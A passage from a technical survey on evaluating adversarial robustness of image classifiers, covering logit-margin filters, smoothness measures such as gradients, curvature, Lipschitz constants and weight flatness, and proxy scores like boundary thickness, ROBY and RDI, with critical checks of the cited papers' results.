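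Two models are too few to show that training for larger margins causes the mismatch. An $\ell_2$ model trained with Ding and colleagues' method had a correlation of 0.66, the lowest of the ten but still fairly strong. Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that consistency occurs when the part of the network before the last layer preserves distances, up to a constant factor, in the directions that lead to the boundary. They present this as a hypothesis, though the distances they measured inside the networks are compatible with it.

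The internal features of the two exceptions still contained some information about distance. Training a small additional network to predict FAB distances from these features, using 5,000 training images, raised the correlations to 0.57 and 0.62. For the Xu model, the share of robust images flagged fell from 83% to 33%.

### Estimating robust accuracy from 500 attacked images

Testers can also estimate a margin-consistent model's robust accuracy with less computation. They attack 500 randomly chosen images and find the logit margin that best separates the robust images from the vulnerable ones. The estimate is the share of all 10,000 test images that the model classifies correctly with a logit margin above that threshold. The estimates were close to the AutoAttack figures for the margin-consistent models but inaccurate for the two models that were not margin-consistent.

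Attacking a random sample of images and reporting the share that survives is already fairly accurate, which limits the saving. With about 300 images, that simple estimate would be wrong by about 2.3 points on average when robust accuracy is near 50%, while Ngnawé and colleagues report average errors below 2 points for most models. Their method is more useful for judging each of the images that nobody attacked.

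The threshold is specific to each model. At a perturbation size of 8/255, 95% of the vulnerable images had a logit margin below 1.2 for one CIFAR-10 model and below 11.0 for another. An image with a logit margin of 5 would count as robust for the first model and vulnerable for the second.

The method also depends on the attack that set the threshold. If masked gradients made FAB overestimate the distances of the 500 images, the error carries over to all the other images. The method is meant for robustly trained models, because in an undefended network almost every image lies close to the boundary, so there is little difference in distance to rank.

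Ngnawé and colleagues found that the adversarial examples from FAB had very small logit margins, so the filter would flag them. But FAB stops as close to the boundary as it can, where the two largest scores are nearly equal. An attacker who knows about the filter and has budget to spare could evade it by continuing past the boundary until the wrong class scores well above the others. The paper leaves such attacks to future work.

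Later work extends the idea but does not settle these questions. *Margin-Consistent Deep Subtyping of Invasive Lung Adenocarcinoma via Perturbation Fidelity* (2026) applies margin consistency to classifying lung cancer from microscope slides, and likewise treats the input margin as informative only in adversarially trained models. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) studied 84 trained networks on ordinary images with changes not chosen by an attacker. The predictions that flipped were mostly those with small logit margins. Among images with similar logit margins, how much the scores moved hardly helped to distinguish correct predictions from incorrect ones. This supports using the logit margin to warn of accidental errors, which is a weaker claim than the one about attacks.

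### Designing a training loss based on logits

If a training loss is designed to enlarge the logit margin, a larger margin is not evidence that it moved inputs farther from the decision boundary, because the network may only have rescaled its scores.

The guaranteed distance $\gamma/L$ requires a bound on the worst-case change in the scores, which a penalty for changes in the output doesn't necessarily provide. For example, Khazem trains with a consistency loss that compares the model's probabilities on an image with those on a randomly perturbed copy. This loss bounds only the average change in the probabilities under random perturbations.

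Rescaling can reduce a consistency loss too. Suppose a two-class model has a logit gap of 2 on an image and 1.5 on its perturbed copy. The probability of the predicted class falls from 0.881 to 0.818. If the logits are multiplied by 10, the gaps become 20 and 15, and both probabilities round to 1.000. The logit margin is now ten times larger and the measured inconsistency has almost disappeared, but the same inputs are still adversarial.

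The designer should therefore fix the scale of the scores during training, or divide the logit margin by an estimate of the slope. Either change has succeeded if the curve of robust accuracy against budget improves under a minimum-distance attack, with AutoAttack as a check at one or two budgets. If the logit margins grow but the curve does not improve, the loss has changed only the scores.

Anyone who plans to use the logit margin as a filter after such training should also remeasure the Kendall correlation. The two exceptions show that a robust model's logit margin can be a poor indicator of distance, although both came from methods that target the input margin. Losses that act on the logits don't always weaken the correlation. Two models trained with logit pairing had correlations of 0.72 and 0.77, in line with the other CIFAR-10 models.

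## Measuring how smoothly the classifier responds to its input

The distance to the decision boundary measures how much an input can change before the classifier assigns it a different label, but it doesn't explain why that distance is large or small. One possible reason for a large distance is that the classifier's output changes slowly as its input changes. Researchers usually call such a classifier smooth, but they use the word for at least five different quantities, and a model that looks smooth by one can look abrupt by another. In the table, $\ell(x)$ is the loss on input $x$ with its correct label, $f$ is an output of the model, and $w$ is the model's weights.

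| Quantity | Formula | Common estimate | Direction of error | Training method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient at a point | $\lVert\nabla_x \ell(x)\rVert$ | Backpropagation at $x$ | Exact at $x$, low as a guide to the steepest slope nearby | Gradient regularization |
| Local Lipschitz constant | $\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le r} \lvert f(x+\delta)-f(x)\rvert / \lVert\delta\rVert$ | Gradient search around $x$, or a product of layer limits | Search low, product high | Lipschitz-constrained layers |
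| Input curvature | Eigenvalues of $\nabla_x^2 \ell(x)$ | Difference between gradients at two nearby points | Low if it misses the most curved direction | Curvature regularization |
| Deviation from a linear approximation | $\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon} \lvert \ell(x+\delta)-\ell(x)-\delta^\top\nabla_x\ell(x)\rvert$ | Gradient search around $x$ | Low | Local linearity regularization |
| Flatness in the weights | $\lVert w\rVert^2\,\mathrm{Tr}\,\nabla_w^2 \ell$ (small when flat) | Closed formula for the last layer, random sampling for others | Exact for the last layer, either way for others | Sharpness-aware minimization |

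Some estimates are the largest value found by a search. The search can miss the true maximum, so these estimates tend to be too low and make the model look smoother than it is.

### Two functions with the same boundary

Suppose a classifier takes a single number $x$ and returns one class when $f(x) = \tanh(kx)$ is positive and the other when it is negative. The decision boundary is at 0 for any positive $k$, so the input $x = 1$ has an input margin of 1. With $k = 1$ the function rises gradually from −1 to 1, and with $k = 50$ it is almost a step. The derivative of $f$ is $k(1-\tanh^2(kx))$.

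| Measured at $x = 1$ | $k = 1$ | $k = 50$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.42 | 7 × 10⁻⁴² |
| Curvature (size of the second derivative) | 0.64 | 7 × 10⁻⁴⁰ |
| Curvature divided by gradient | 1.5 | 100 |
| Deviation from a linear approximation within distance 1 | 0.34 | 1.00 |
| Steepest average slope from $x = 1$ to a point within distance 1 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| Steepest slope anywhere within distance 1 | 1 | 50 |
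| Input margin | 1 | 1 |

The abrupt function has a much smaller gradient at the data point, so the gradient there wrongly ranks it as the smoother of the two. A gradient-following attack that starts at that point stalls because the computed gradient rounds to zero. Curvature at the data point gives the same wrong ranking. *Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022) proposes dividing curvature by the size of the gradient, since raw curvature depends on the gradient's scale. That ratio ranks the two functions correctly, but a computer can't calculate it after rounding both numbers to zero.

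Deviation from a linear approximation also ranks them correctly, but only because the neighbourhood reaches the boundary. Within distance 0.9, the deviation for $k = 50$ is about 0.0001. The function is flat in that region and the label does not change, but the measurement does not detect the jump just beyond it.

The steepest slope of 50 is correct but gives only a weak bound on distance. Dividing $f(1)$ by the steepest slope anywhere nearby guarantees a distance of 0.76 for $k = 1$ and only 0.02 for $k = 50$, although the true distance is 1 for both. The proof of the margin-over-Lipschitz bound needs only slopes measured from the data point. With those slopes, the bound is exactly 1 for both functions.

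The example also describes a real classifier, because a two-class model with a logit gap of $2kx$ has softmax probabilities that differ by exactly $\tanh(kx)$. The model with $k = 50$ is the model with $k = 1$ with its logits multiplied by 50. Both models' logits have a constant slope and no curvature, and the ratio of logit gap to slope is the same in both. The apparent smoothness at $x = 1$ comes entirely from the softmax, so a tester should measure slopes on the logits and compare them with the logit margin.

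### Penalizing the gradient

Gradient regularization adds the size of the input gradient to the training loss:

$$\ell(x) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\lVert\nabla_x \ell(x)\rVert^2 .$$

Against $\ell_\infty$ attacks, the appropriate norm for the gradient is the sum of its components' absolute values. Training on this loss requires second derivatives, because each weight update depends on how the gradient changes with the weights. In the experiments of *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2017), this slightly more than doubled the training time per batch. Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, avoided the second derivatives by taking a small step along the gradient and measuring how much the loss changed. On ImageNet, their training took only 50% longer than ordinary training.

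Many earlier defences that aimed for small gradients turned out to be masking them, so Finlay and Oberman worked out what else a model needs. Let $m(x)$ be the gap between the correct class's output and its strongest rival's, and let $\omega(\epsilon)$ be the largest error of a linear approximation to this gap within distance $\epsilon$. The label cannot change within that distance if

$$m(x) > \epsilon\,\lVert\nabla_x m(x)\rVert + \omega(\epsilon).$$

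A small gradient therefore does not ensure robustness if the gap is also small or the linear approximation is poor. A designer can shrink the gradient by dividing the logits by a large number before the softmax, but this also shrinks the gap by making the class probabilities nearly equal. Dividing by a very small number moves the probabilities close to 0 or 1, but makes the steepest slope grow without limit, as raising $k$ does in the tanh example.

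The formula is a proof only if $\omega(\epsilon)$ is a true upper limit. Finlay and Oberman could only estimate that limit, by sampling large errors and fitting an extreme value distribution to them, so they call the result a heuristic measure. They also checked for masking by attacking their models with methods that don't use gradients.

### Curvature and linearity

Curvature measures how quickly the gradient itself changes. For a CIFAR-10 image, the second derivatives of the loss form a matrix with 3,072 rows and columns, called the Hessian, and its eigenvalues give the curvature in 3,072 perpendicular directions. Computing the whole matrix would take far too long. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, instead estimated its effect in a direction $z$ from two gradients:

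$$Hz \approx \frac{\nabla_x \ell(x+hz)-\nabla_x \ell(x)}{h}.$$

The step $h$ should not be too small. A network built from ReLU units, which output either their input or zero, computes a function made of flat pieces joined at creases. The curvature of its logits is therefore exactly zero almost everywhere, even if the function bends sharply at a crease nearby. A larger step crosses some of these creases, so the measurement includes the bending.

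Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also derived how curvature affects the input margin, assuming that the loss is quadratic near the image. Let $c$ be the rise in loss needed to change the label, $g$ the length of the gradient, and $\nu$ the largest eigenvalue. The $\ell_2$ distance to the boundary is then at least

$$\frac{g}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1+\frac{2\nu c}{g^2}}-1\right).$$

If $c$ and $g$ are both 1, this distance is 1 when there is no curvature and 0.5 when $\nu = 4$. So two images with the same loss and gradient can have quite different margins.

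They then fine-tuned a ResNet-18 on adversarial examples and found much lower curvature on a sample of 100 test images. At a budget of 4/255, the original network kept 38.0% accuracy under one-step FGSM but only 0.2% under 20 steps of PGD. Fine-tuning raised these to 61.0% and 56.9%. FGSM was almost as effective as PGD against the fine-tuned network because the network's gradient stayed accurate over a longer distance.

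To test whether low curvature itself improves robustness or is only a side effect of adversarial training, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained networks with a curvature penalty and no adversarial examples. They penalized changes in the gradient only along directions where they expected high curvature, which saves computation but leaves other directions unpenalized. With perturbations of up to 8/255, a ResNet-18 trained this way had 36.3% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 43.7% after adversarial training and 0% after ordinary training. Reducing curvature therefore seems to account for much, but not all, of the benefit of adversarial training.

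*Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (Qin, Martens and colleagues, 2019) used 50 steps of PGD to search the whole perturbation budget for the loss's largest deviation from a linear approximation. The deviation was around 10 in networks trained against one or two steps of PGD, and around 0.1 in those trained against four or more. Training with one or two steps had produced loss surfaces so uneven that short attacks failed to find effective perturbations, as in catastrophic overfitting.

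A linear loss can still be steep, so linearity alone does not make a model robust. If $E(x)$ is the largest deviation within the budget, then for every permitted change $\delta$,

$$\lvert\ell(x+\delta)-\ell(x)\rvert \;\le\; \lvert\delta^\top\nabla_x\ell(x)\rvert + E(x).$$

Local linearity regularization penalizes both terms on the right. Finding the worst $\delta$ still takes a search at every training step, but Qin and colleagues needed fewer search steps than adversarial training and trained an ImageNet model five times faster. The table shows their results for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. All the models use the same network design and a smooth replacement for ReLU.

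| Training method | Clean accuracy | Weak attack | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.1% | 56.8% | 48.8% |
| TRADES | 87.4% | 51.6% | 49.5% |
| Curvature regularization | 84.3% | 48.6% | 45.4% |
| Local linearity regularization | 86.8% | 54.2% | 51.1% |

Adversarial training has the highest accuracy under the weak attack but only the third highest under the strongest. Its accuracy drops eight points between the two attacks, while that of the other methods drops two or three. A linear loss surface makes the result of a low-compute attack more reliable, which is useful to a tester even when it doesn't make the model more robust.

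Some methods check linearity at fewer points. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) penalizes deviation from linearity only at the change that FGSM finds, to prevent catastrophic overfitting during one-step training. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) measures linearity between randomly chosen points near each of 10,000 ImageNet images. Gradient regularization and adversarial training both reduced the linearity error by about two orders of magnitude compared with ordinary training. A method that targets one kind of smoothness can thus improve another, although an average over random points can miss a sharp bend.

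### Lipschitz constants across training methods

A designer can limit the Lipschitz constant of a whole network by building every layer so that it never increases the $\ell_2$ distance between two inputs. A chain of such layers can't increase distances either, so the network's constant is at most 1 and doesn't need to be estimated. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) shows that this design also yields a simple upper limit on curvature, the sum of the layers' own limits. The disadvantage is that the network is less flexible. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues judged in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) that the best methods for training networks with a global limit did not produce very expressive functions.

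For a network without such a limit, the tester has to search for steep slopes. Random noise is a poor way to find them, because in 3,072 dimensions a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the steepest one. Khazem estimates sensitivity as the average change in the logits per unit of random noise. For a linear function, this estimate would be only about 1.4% of the steepest $\ell_2$ slope, though it can still be useful for comparing models.

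Yang and colleagues used a directed search. For each of $n$ test images they looked for the point $x_i'$ within the budget that gives the steepest slope from the image, and averaged the results:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\lVert x_i'-x_i\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \frac{\lVert f(x_i)-f(x_i')\rVert_1}{\lVert x_i-x_i'\rVert_\infty}.$$

The numerator adds up the changes in all the outputs. The search takes ten gradient steps of length $\epsilon/5$, much like PGD. It only finds slopes that the classifier actually has, so the estimate can't exceed the true maximum, but masked gradients can make it far too low.

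The table gives their estimates for CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031 and for Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, at 0.005. Robust accuracy is accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack. Robust self-training minimizes a weighted sum of the clean and adversarial losses, here with a weight of 2. The constants for the two datasets are not comparable because the networks, images and budgets differ.

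| Training method | CIFAR-10 constant | Robust accuracy | Restricted ImageNet constant | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 425.7 | 0.0% | 32,229 | 7.9% |
| Gradient regularization | 28.5 | 21.3% | 887 | 62.1% |
| Local linearity regularization | 94.7 | 22.1% | 4,796 | 52.6% |
| Robust self-training | 23.8 | 41.8% | 394 | 81.4% |
| Adversarial training | 26.2 | 43.5% | 288 | 82.3% |
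| TRADES, β = 1 | 28.0 | 43.7% | 2,145 | 79.9% |
| TRADES, β = 3 | 22.4 | 46.6% | 397 | 82.3% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 13.1 | 48.6% | 201 | 82.1% |

A constant of 425.7 would let the CIFAR-10 outputs change by a total of about 13 if the steepest slope continued to the edge of the budget. With adversarial training, the total would be 0.8. Robust models generally have much smaller constants than ordinary ones. The constant also falls as β rises, as expected, because TRADES directly penalizes changes in the output.

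Among the models that had some protection, however, the constant was a poor guide to robust accuracy. Yang and colleagues say gradient regularization produces much less smooth models than adversarial training, but the two constants they report on CIFAR-10 are close, at 28.5 and 26.2, and adversarial training has twice the robust accuracy. On Restricted ImageNet, TRADES with β = 1 has a constant more than twice that of gradient regularization, yet its robust accuracy is almost 18 points higher. One possible reason is that the estimate doesn't account for the logit margin, which the paper doesn't report.

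The smoothest model was not always the most robust. On MNIST, with the smaller of two networks, TRADES with β = 6 had a Lipschitz constant of 2.9 and a robust accuracy of 93.7%, while adversarial training had a higher constant (8.8) and a higher robust accuracy (97.2%).

The results for the two regularization methods also depend on how researchers apply them. Yang and colleagues' own version of local linearity regularization kept 22% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, while Qin and colleagues reported 51% or more under a stronger attack. Yang's version reached 91.4% clean accuracy, about five points higher than Qin's, which suggests that its penalty was weaker. For gradient regularization, Yang and colleagues give a formula with the $\ell_2$ norm of the gradient, but their attacks used the $\ell_\infty$ norm. Finlay and Oberman recommend the $\ell_1$ norm of the gradient for such attacks.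 The table is therefore better evidence about these trained models than about the best each method can do.

### The effect of dropout

Yang and colleagues also tested dropout, a standard technique that switches off random neurons during training to reduce overfitting. They used a dropout rate of 0.5 on SVHN, a set of house number photos, and 0.2 on CIFAR-10. Each cell in the table gives the value without dropout, then the value with it.

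| Training method | SVHN constant | SVHN robust accuracy | CIFAR-10 constant | CIFAR-10 robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 16.5 → 11.7 | 54.2% → 57.9% | 26.2 → 31.6 | 43.5% → 43.1% |
| Robust self-training | 23.2 → 17.6 | 51.4% → 55.2% | 23.8 → 34.5 | 41.8% → 40.2% |
| TRADES, β = 3 | 10.2 → 5.0 | 54.4% → 62.4% | 22.4 → 14.7 | 46.6% → 49.0% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 5.2 → 3.3 | 58.1% → 63.2% | 13.1 → 8.1 | 48.6% → 52.3% |

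On CIFAR-10, dropout raised the constant by 20% for adversarial training and by 45% for robust self-training, although the paper states at one point that dropout lowers it for all methods. In all eight comparisons, robust accuracy and the constant moved in opposite directions. This is better evidence for a link between the two than the comparison across training methods, because each pair differs only in dropout. But each figure comes from a single training run, and some of the changes in accuracy are small.

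Dropout probably helps by reducing overfitting. For TRADES with β = 3 on SVHN, it cut the gap between training and test robust accuracy from 33 points to 8. Without robust training, dropout had little effect. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network's constant fell from 426 to 384, and its robust accuracy stayed at zero.

### Flatness in the weights

Training ends in a flat minimum if the loss is low and stays low when the weights change slightly. Sharpness-aware minimization seeks such minima by reducing the loss at nearby weights as well as at the current ones. Researchers first studied flatness because models at flat minima seemed to perform better on new data, and some later found that robust models tend to have flatter minima too. *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2021), for example, measures how much perturbing the weights changes the loss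 on adversarial examples.

A linear model shows why flatness in the weights can limit the effect of changing an input. The model multiplies weights by inputs, so any change to an input has the same effect as some change to the weights. Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025) extend this argument to deep networks in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*. They conclude that flatness implies robustness near the inputs where it is measured, but not in general.

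They divide a network into a feature extractor $\phi$ and a last layer with weights $w$, followed by a softmax, and define relative sharpness as the size of the last layer's weights squared times the trace of its Hessian. For one image and the cross-entropy loss, this equals

$$\kappa = \lVert w\rVert^2 \cdot \sum_{j=1}^{K} p_j(1-p_j) \cdot \lVert\phi(x)\rVert^2 ,$$

where $p_j$ is the probability that the model gives to class $j$. A low value means a flat loss. The argument then has three steps:

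1. If $\phi$ has a Lipschitz constant $L$, an input change of length $d$ changes the features by at most $Ld$. If the feature vector has a length of at least $\rho$, the relative change is at most $Ld/\rho$.
2. The last layer is linear, so this change in the features has the same effect on the logits as a relative change of the same size in $w$.
3. Near a minimum the loss has no slope in $w$, so its increase depends on the curvature, which $\kappa$ limits, and on a smaller remainder.

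For inputs of length at most 1, $K$ classes and $m$ features, the result is

$$\text{increase in loss} \;\le\; \frac{L^2\kappa}{2\rho^2}\,d^2 + \frac{KmL^6}{24\rho^3}\,d^3 .$$

Reducing $\kappa$ shrinks only the first term, so the second term limits the distance that the formula can guarantee even when $\kappa$ is zero. Suppose that $L = 10$, $\rho = 1$, $K = 10$ and $m = 512$, and the loss on the original image is close to zero. The predicted label stays correct while the loss is below $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, because the correct class then has more than half of the probability. For an image of length 1, the formula guarantees this up to a distance of about 0.0015. Walter and colleagues do not present the bound as a practical certificate.

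The argument depends heavily on two of its premises. The first is a limit on how fast the features change with the input, which is already a kind of smoothness, and flatness of the last layer can't replace it. The second is that the loss on the image has zero gradient in $w$. For the cross-entropy loss, this holds only when the model gives the correct class a probability of 1. A trained network comes close to this on images it classifies correctly with high confidence, but for other images the bound needs an additional term proportional to $d$.

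Confidence also affects $\kappa$. With two classes, the sum in the formula is $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct class. This sum is 0.02 when $p = 0.99$, 0.5 when $p = 0.5$, and 0.02 again when $p = 0.01$, so the classifier's response is as flat for a confident mistake as for a confident correct answer.

Walter and colleagues observed this while attacking a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. As ten steps of PGD moved an image within a budget of 8/255, relative sharpness rose to a peak at the decision boundary and then fell almost to zero, while the loss remained high. The attack had ended in what they call the "Uncanny Valley", a large, flat region where the model was confidently wrong. They saw the same pattern in other network designs and on CIFAR-100. A threshold on sharpness separated clean images from adversarial ones with 92% accuracy, but they did not test an attacker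 who knew about the threshold and could stop closer to the boundary.

It is also easy to make a full-sized network flat without improving it, as in the tanh example. In another experiment they multiplied the last layer's weights by a factor $s$, which leaves every prediction unchanged. The factor $\lVert w\rVert^2$ in $\kappa$ grows as $s^2$, but $p(1-p)$ shrinks exponentially. For a two-class image with a logit gap of 4, multiplying the weights by 5 reduces $\kappa$ by a factor of about 340,000. As $s$ rose from 1 to 100, accuracy under ten-step PGD rose from 0% to 93%, the same as clean accuracy. Yet the adversarial examples made for the original network fooled every scaled version.

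Strong scaling kept a network's loss almost constant along the path of a weak attack up to some distance from the image, after which the loss rose suddenly. The flat stretch was wider around images with lower sharpness, as the theory predicts, but not wide enough to keep the label from changing. An adversarially trained ResNet-18 had flat stretches about 20 times wider than the ordinary network's. Its Hessian trace was still slightly larger, about 1.0 compared with 0.6, because it was less confident. Ranking the two networks by this trace, with the flatter one first, would therefore put the far more robust network second.

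The claim that flat minima are robust holds only in a limited form. If the features change slowly and the model is confident and correct on an image, a flatter last layer limits how fast the loss rises near that image. Walter and colleagues argue that a more useful measure would have to separate the stability of the features from the confidence of the last layer. Until somebody develops one, a tester should count a flat minimum as evidence of robustness only alongside a measured input margin.

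## Cheap scores that stand in for an attack

Someone comparing hundreds of models, or checking one after every epoch of training, may not have time to run a strong attack each time. Researchers have therefore proposed proxy scores, which testers can compute faster and report in place of robust accuracy or beside it. The logit margin can serve as a proxy for single inputs, while other scores apply to a whole model.

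### Boundary thickness

Boundary thickness measures how gradually a model's probabilities change on the way from one class to another. Yang, Khanna and colleagues (2020), in *Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models*, compute it by taking an image $x$ that the model puts in class $i$ and attacking it towards a random other class $j$. They then follow the straight line from $x$ to the attacked image $x'$. With $g$ as the probability of class $i$ minus that of class $j$, the thickness is the average length of the part of the line where $g$ lies between two chosen values:

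$$\Theta = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\|x-x'\| \int_0^1 \mathbf{1}\{\alpha < g(x(t)) < \beta\}\,dt\right], \qquad x(t) = t\,x + (1-t)\,x'.$$

Usually $\alpha = 0$ and $\beta = 0.75$, so the score is the distance over which the model's lead for class $i$ falls from 0.75 to 0. Each measurement used 320 images, a 20-step $\ell_2$ attack and 128 points along each line. This takes far less computation than attacking a whole test set, but the score still depends on an attack, and the attack's faults can carry over to it.

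To test the score, they trained a ResNet-18 adversarially on CIFAR-10 in 16 settings, varying the learning rate, penalties on large weights, image augmentation and training time. Models with thicker boundaries had higher robust accuracy on test images and a smaller gap between training and test robust accuracy. The pattern also held in 12 shorter runs and for other values of $\beta$ and the attack size. All these models share one network design and one training method.

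Thickness is less informative for comparing models trained with different methods. Mixup, which trains on blends of two images with blended labels, produced thicker boundaries than ordinary training, but a ResNet-18 trained with mixup kept only 2.0% accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255. A variant that also blends images with pure noise thickened the boundary further but raised accuracy under the same attack to only 11.7%.

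Thickness also depends on the scale of the logits. Suppose a two-class linear model has a logit gap of 20 on an image, and the gap shrinks by 100 per unit of distance toward the boundary, so the boundary is 0.2 away. The lead in probability is 0.75 when the gap is $\ln 7 \approx 1.95$, so the thickness is 1.95/100, or about 0.02. Dividing the logits by 10 leaves the boundary at 0.2 but raises the thickness to about 0.2. Weight penalties and early stopping tend to keep logits small, so logit scale may explain part of the correlation across the 16 settings.

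### The claim that margin ranks models worse

Yang, Khanna and colleagues also report that ordering their models by thickness orders them by robustness, while ordering them by margin does not. This would be surprising if they had measured the input margin accurately, because true robust accuracy depends directly on that margin.

They approximated the margin by the distance from the image to the boundary, measured along the same line to the attacked image. This is equivalent to setting $\alpha = 0$ and $\beta = 1$. The line leads towards a randomly chosen class, which is often not the nearest, so this distance is only an upper bound on the input margin. The bound may be looser for some models than for others.

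Two further choices weaken the comparison. The distances are in the $\ell_2$ norm, although the models were under an $\ell_\infty$ budget. The stated procedure also uses training images, while robust accuracy is measured on test images. Training for up to 400 epochs can move the boundary away from the training images without moving it away from new ones.

As $\beta$ rose from 0.9 to 1, the thickness score kept separating the models until $\beta$ was close to 1, then suddenly stopped. When $\beta$ is below 1, the score leaves out the part of the line where the model is almost certain of its answer, which can be most of the distance to the boundary. The experiment shows that thickness differs from the approximate margin measured at $\beta = 1$, but not that the input margin is a poor guide to robustness. A fairer test would run a minimum-distance attack such as FAB on test images, in the norm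 of the threat model. Ngnawé and colleagues' results suggest that FAB distances are accurate enough for this.

### Class spread in feature space

ROBY and RDI need no attack. Both start by running ordinary test images through the network and recording their features. They then measure whether images that the model puts in the same class form tight groups, well separated from other classes. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *ROBY*, compute for each pair of classes

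$$\text{ROBY}_{ij} = s_i + s_j - d_{ij},$$

where $s_i$ is the average distance of class $i$'s features from their centre and $d_{ij}$ is the distance between the two centres. They rescale these values and average them over all pairs, and a lower score is supposed to mean a more robust model. One of the paper's equations subtracts the spread from 1, which would reverse its effect, but its algorithm uses the spread itself.

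Chen and colleagues compared ten ordinarily trained networks on each of CIFAR-10, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. The correlation between ROBY and PGD's success rate ranged from 0.89 to 0.98. On CIFAR-10, ROBY took 0.2 seconds and PGD took 31. However, their $\ell_\infty$ attack succeeded on only 39% of images against one undefended CIFAR-10 network, so the attack was probably weak.

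ROBY's results for adversarially trained models are much less favourable. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training changed ResNet50's score only from 0.4138 to 0.4133. An undefended ResNet101 scored 0.209, while nine of the ten adversarially trained networks scored between 0.308 and 0.600. A lower score means greater robustness, so the undefended network ranks as more robust than those nine. The score seems to depend much more on network design than on adversarial training.

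Song, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *RDI*, point out a likely reason for ROBY's errors. ROBY rescales each model's values to run from 0 to 1, using that model's own minimum and maximum. Pair values of 1, 2 and 3 then give the same score as 10, 20 and 30, so differences in size between models disappear. Their Robustness Difference Index (RDI) uses a ratio instead:

$$\text{RDI} = \frac{B - W}{\max(B, W)}.$$

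Here $W$ is the average distance from an image's features to the centre of its class, and $B$ is the average distance from the class centres to their common centre. A higher score is supposed to mean a more robust model. The table shows the paper's results for six ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 networks, with attack success averaged over four attacks.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Attack success | ROBY | RDI |
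|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 81.3% | 91.1% | 0.439 | 0.395 |
| ResNet101 | 83.4% | 83.6% | 0.384 | 0.432 |
| ResNet50 | 84.2% | 81.2% | 0.506 | 0.442 |
| DenseNet121 | 84.0% | 79.7% | 0.489 | 0.445 |
| DenseNet161 | 82.1% | 78.2% | 0.440 | 0.475 |
| AlexNet | 80.8% | 74.8% | 0.413 | 0.485 |

RDI ranks all six classifiers in the same order as the attacks do. ROBY orders 8 of the 15 pairs correctly, about as many as guessing would. RDI's order also matched the attacks' within each of the other datasets, which brings the total to 31 image classifiers and five speech classifiers.

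RDI took 4.4 seconds on average and PGD took 133, about thirty times as long. But attacking only a random thirtieth of the images would save about as much time. With a test set of 10,000, that would still give a fairly accurate estimate of accuracy under the attack, whereas RDI gives only a ranking.

### A different index with the same name

*Auto-ART* includes a score that it calls the Robustness Diagnostic Index, also shortened to RDI. It replaces $B$ with $D$, the average distance between pairs of class centres:

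$$\text{RDI}_{\text{Auto-ART}} = \frac{D - W}{D + 10^{-8}}, \quad \text{limited to the range 0 to 1}.$$

For ten equally spaced classes, $D$ is about 1.49 times $B$. A network with $B = 1$ and $W = 0.6$ then scores 0.40 on Song and colleagues' index and 0.60 on *Auto-ART*'s, so a reader needs to know which formula produced a score.

*Auto-ART* interprets scores above 0.7 as high robustness, 0.4 to 0.7 as moderate, 0.2 to 0.4 as low, and anything less as very low. According to the paper, these thresholds were chosen on ten CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench by maximizing the Kendall correlation with AutoAttack's ranking. But a rank correlation depends only on the order of the scores, so moving a threshold doesn't change it unless the tester first groups the scores into bands. The paper doesn't describe doing this.

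The ten models give little other support for the thresholds. None scores below 0.2, and only one scores below 0.4. The 0.7 threshold puts a model that scores 0.72 in a higher band than one that scores 0.68, although the first has slightly lower robust accuracy (66.1% versus 66.6%). The paper concedes that a high rank correlation doesn't make the values meaningful as deployment thresholds.

The ranking is better supported. *Auto-ART*'s scores put 42 of the 45 pairs in the same order as AutoAttack, a Kendall correlation of 0.87. The paper reports 0.82, perhaps because it averages over five random seeds. Its claim that RDI is 30 times faster than AutoAttack is harder to check. The text gives 12 seconds for RDI and 360 for AutoAttack, but the runtime table gives 11.8 and 5,420 seconds for the largest network, which would make RDI about 460 times faster.

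### Signals along an attack's path

A tester who does run an attack can record what happens at each step and try to estimate the model's robustness from that. Durgule tested three such signals on Fashion-MNIST: the loss, the cosine similarity between successive gradients, and the number of steps until the model first gives a wrong answer.

Durgule trained one small network with two convolutional layers, once normally and twice adversarially, with $\ell_\infty$ budgets of 0.1 and 0.2, and repeated the experiments with three random seeds. Clean accuracy was between 84% and 92%. For each model, Durgule recorded 20 steps of PGD on 3,000 correctly classified images, from one random starting point per image, and measured robust accuracy with a separate attack that used three restarts.

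Steps to failure clearly separated the adversarially trained models, while gradient alignment and the average loss curve did not reflect their differences in robust accuracy. This is useful evidence against judging robustness by the shape of a loss curve, but it comes from one author, one small design and an easy dataset.

Steps to failure also succeeds partly by construction. If an image never fails within 20 steps, this run of the attack could not break it, so the distribution of steps to failure already contains an estimate of robust accuracy. Computing that distribution saves no attack time. A model with zero gradients would never fail, so it would look perfectly robust.

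Step counts are also hard to compare across budgets. Durgule set the step size to a quarter of the budget, so one step changes a pixel value by up to 0.025 at the smaller budget and 0.05 at the larger. An image that fails after two steps at the larger budget may have changed as much as one that fails after four steps at the smaller.

### How to validate a proxy score

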